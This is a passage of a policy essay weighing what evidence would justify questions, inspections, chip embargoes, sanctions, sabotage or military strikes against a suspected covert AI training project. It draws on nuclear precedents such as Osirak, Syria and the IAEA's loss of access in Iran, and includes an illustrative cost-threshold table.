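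The law also puts the burden of proof on the attacker. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the United States claimed that its attacks on Iranian oil platforms were self-defence, and the International Court of Justice required it to prove that Iran was responsible for the earlier attacks on ships. The court ruled that the evidence that Iran had laid one mine was insufficient, calling it "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

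When the suspected state controls the evidence, an accuser may be allowed to rely more on circumstantial evidence. The International Court of Justice allowed this in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), provided the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt. The court gave no percentage, but a probability of 27% or even 72% would clearly fall short.

A government that believed extinction was near might ignore all this, but the law would still affect K, because other countries are more likely to punish an attack they consider illegal.

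### What the strike on Osirak did

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel said Iraq would have used the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

*Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, found that Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Inspectors had visited the reactor, but until 1991 they and intelligence agencies largely missed the enrichment programme that replaced it.

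Supporters of the strike can point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but nobody knows whether it would have had one by then without the strike. In the formula, however, e should measure a strike's effect on the whole programme over many years. It could be negative if an attack persuades a state to start again in secret with more people.

Syria offers better evidence for using force. In September 2007 Israel destroyed an undeclared reactor there, and no evidence has emerged that Syria rebuilt it. President George W. Bush had declined Israel's request that the United States bomb the site. American intelligence agencies were confident that it was a reactor but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting the plutonium. The two governments knew roughly the same facts but made different decisions, partly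 because a nuclear-armed Syria would have been a greater danger to Israel than to the United States.

### What inspectors lost in Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, so they never went. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

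The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, Reuters reports. In October 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

But the most dangerous material, the uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%, probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. ThePrint reported in February 2026 that the IAEA and Western powers believed most of it was intact.

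IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) reports that inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the stock's estimated 440.9 kg before the attacks, but that the agency could no longer provide any information on its size, composition or location. The agency listed 13 declared facilities that the 2025 strikes had not damaged, but during the reporting period it had inspected only those at the Bushehr power station.

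Satellite images could not replace inspections. They showed regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment* also reports activity at two other enrichment sites, but the International Atomic Energy Agency could not confirm the purpose of that activity without access.

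Diplomacy has not restored access either. Iran and the agency agreed on inspection procedures in September 2025, but Iran ended the arrangement on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Grossi asked the council in October for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

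Iran says it can't discuss a return to inspections while the American president threatens further attacks, The Times of Israel reports. This is the problem of compliance going unrewarded, since inspectors' findings could help someone choose the next targets. The threats also give Iran a convenient excuse. Inspectors had been unable to visit its centrifuge workshops since it stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, so the strikes didn't cause all of the uncertainty.

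Whatever its sympathies, the Iranian news site Tabnak, which published the November report, was right that an inability to verify is not proof of diversion. The strikes reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium but left other governments much less able to judge what it was doing with the uranium it already had.

An attack on a data centre could have a similar result. It would destroy chips, but a copy of the trained model could survive elsewhere, as the uranium apparently did. Inspectors might also be unable to tell how many chips the owner had moved out beforehand. Before striking, an attacker who wanted to keep track of the rest of the programme would have to plan for inspectors to return.

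### Why states rarely demand inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. Such an inspection seems an obvious step between suspicion and force, but no member requested one in the first 25 years after the convention took effect in 1997, despite repeated accusations of cheating.

A request for a challenge inspection is a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal how it got its information. If inspectors find nothing, even because they searched poorly, the accuser looks foolish and the suspect looks innocent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states don't invoke challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator.

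The IAEA's equivalent, called a special inspection, is also rare. The agency demanded one in North Korea in February 1993, after its measurements and American satellite images suggested hidden nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and the following month announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The demand exposed a serious problem, but the agency could not force North Korea to open the sites.

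Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. False alarms would still occur. If a country had 300 large data centres and the trigger wrongly flagged 5% of them each year, inspectors would carry out 15 unnecessary inspections. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, which would leave five for everything else.

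Inspections might work better if they were routine. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles initially gave each side 20 short-notice inspections a year, though only at listed sites, and a government could use them without accusing anyone. An AI agreement could extend this approach to unlisted sites by requiring members to make a minimum number of visits each year, some at random.

### From a question to a strike

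The table applies the formula to a range of responses. H is 100 throughout, and all the figures are illustrations.

| Response | Cost, K | Chance of success, e | Better than doing nothing if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for an explanation | 0.1 | 5% | 2% |
| Demand access to a site | 2 | 50% | 4% |
| Stop deliveries of new chips | 3 | 30% | 10% |
| Impose broad sanctions | 8 | 40% | 20% |
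| Sabotage the site covertly | 5 | 20% | 25% |
| Strike a state without nuclear weapons | 20 | 50% | 40% |
| Strike a nuclear power | 70 | 50% | never |

The cost of 70 in the last row includes a 5% chance of a war that costs 1,000. With a larger H, this row would also have a threshold below 100%.

One unexplained observation is enough to justify asking the other state a question, since most answers will be innocent and asking imposes little burden. Under MIRI's draft, that state would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days.

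A demand for access needs a named site and a reason that a neutral expert would find credible, such as a large power supply to a building with no known use. The draft gives the state 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves, which makes it harder to remove evidence. Even if the council decided at once, the question and the visit could take six days. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's ceiling in three days, so inspectors can catch the owner of such a cluster this way but may not prevent the training run. If the suspects are a private group, their own government may be willing to send in the police, which is faster and much less dangerous.

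Stopping chip deliveries is the response best suited to putting the burden of proof on the suspected member. The draft lets members buy chips because they accept monitoring, so a member that won't explain a suspicious site can reasonably lose access to chips until it does. If the suspicion proves wrong, deliveries can resume.

Sanctions hurt more people, and they work only if many countries join in. Those countries' governments will want evidence they can examine themselves, such as a finding by the agreement's technical body, or a suspected country's refusal of a discreet inspection combined with an independent sign that it has a project. A secret intelligence report is unlikely to persuade governments other than the one that wrote it, especially after the intelligence failure over Iraq in 2003.

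Covert sabotage should need almost as much evidence as a strike. The formula gives it a low threshold only because it appears to do little harm, but the harm could grow quickly if the target discovered who was responsible. The saboteur also has to know what the computers are doing, since a mistake could shut down a hospital or a power grid.

To justify a strike, a government would need strong evidence from independent sources that the project exists, is at the targeted site, and is close to something very dangerous. It would also need good reason to think that milder measures had failed or would take too long, and that destroying the site would stop the project. A lack of proof that the country has no such project meets none of these requirements.

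Even excellent evidence of a covert project may not justify a strike on a nuclear power. The other members could still withdraw from the agreement and resume AI development. On the earlier figures for the risks of a race, the agreement is safer than the race only while the chance of a covert project is below 12%. An unresolved alarm that put the chance at 27% would therefore be a reason to leave, unless an inspection lowered it to 3.5%.
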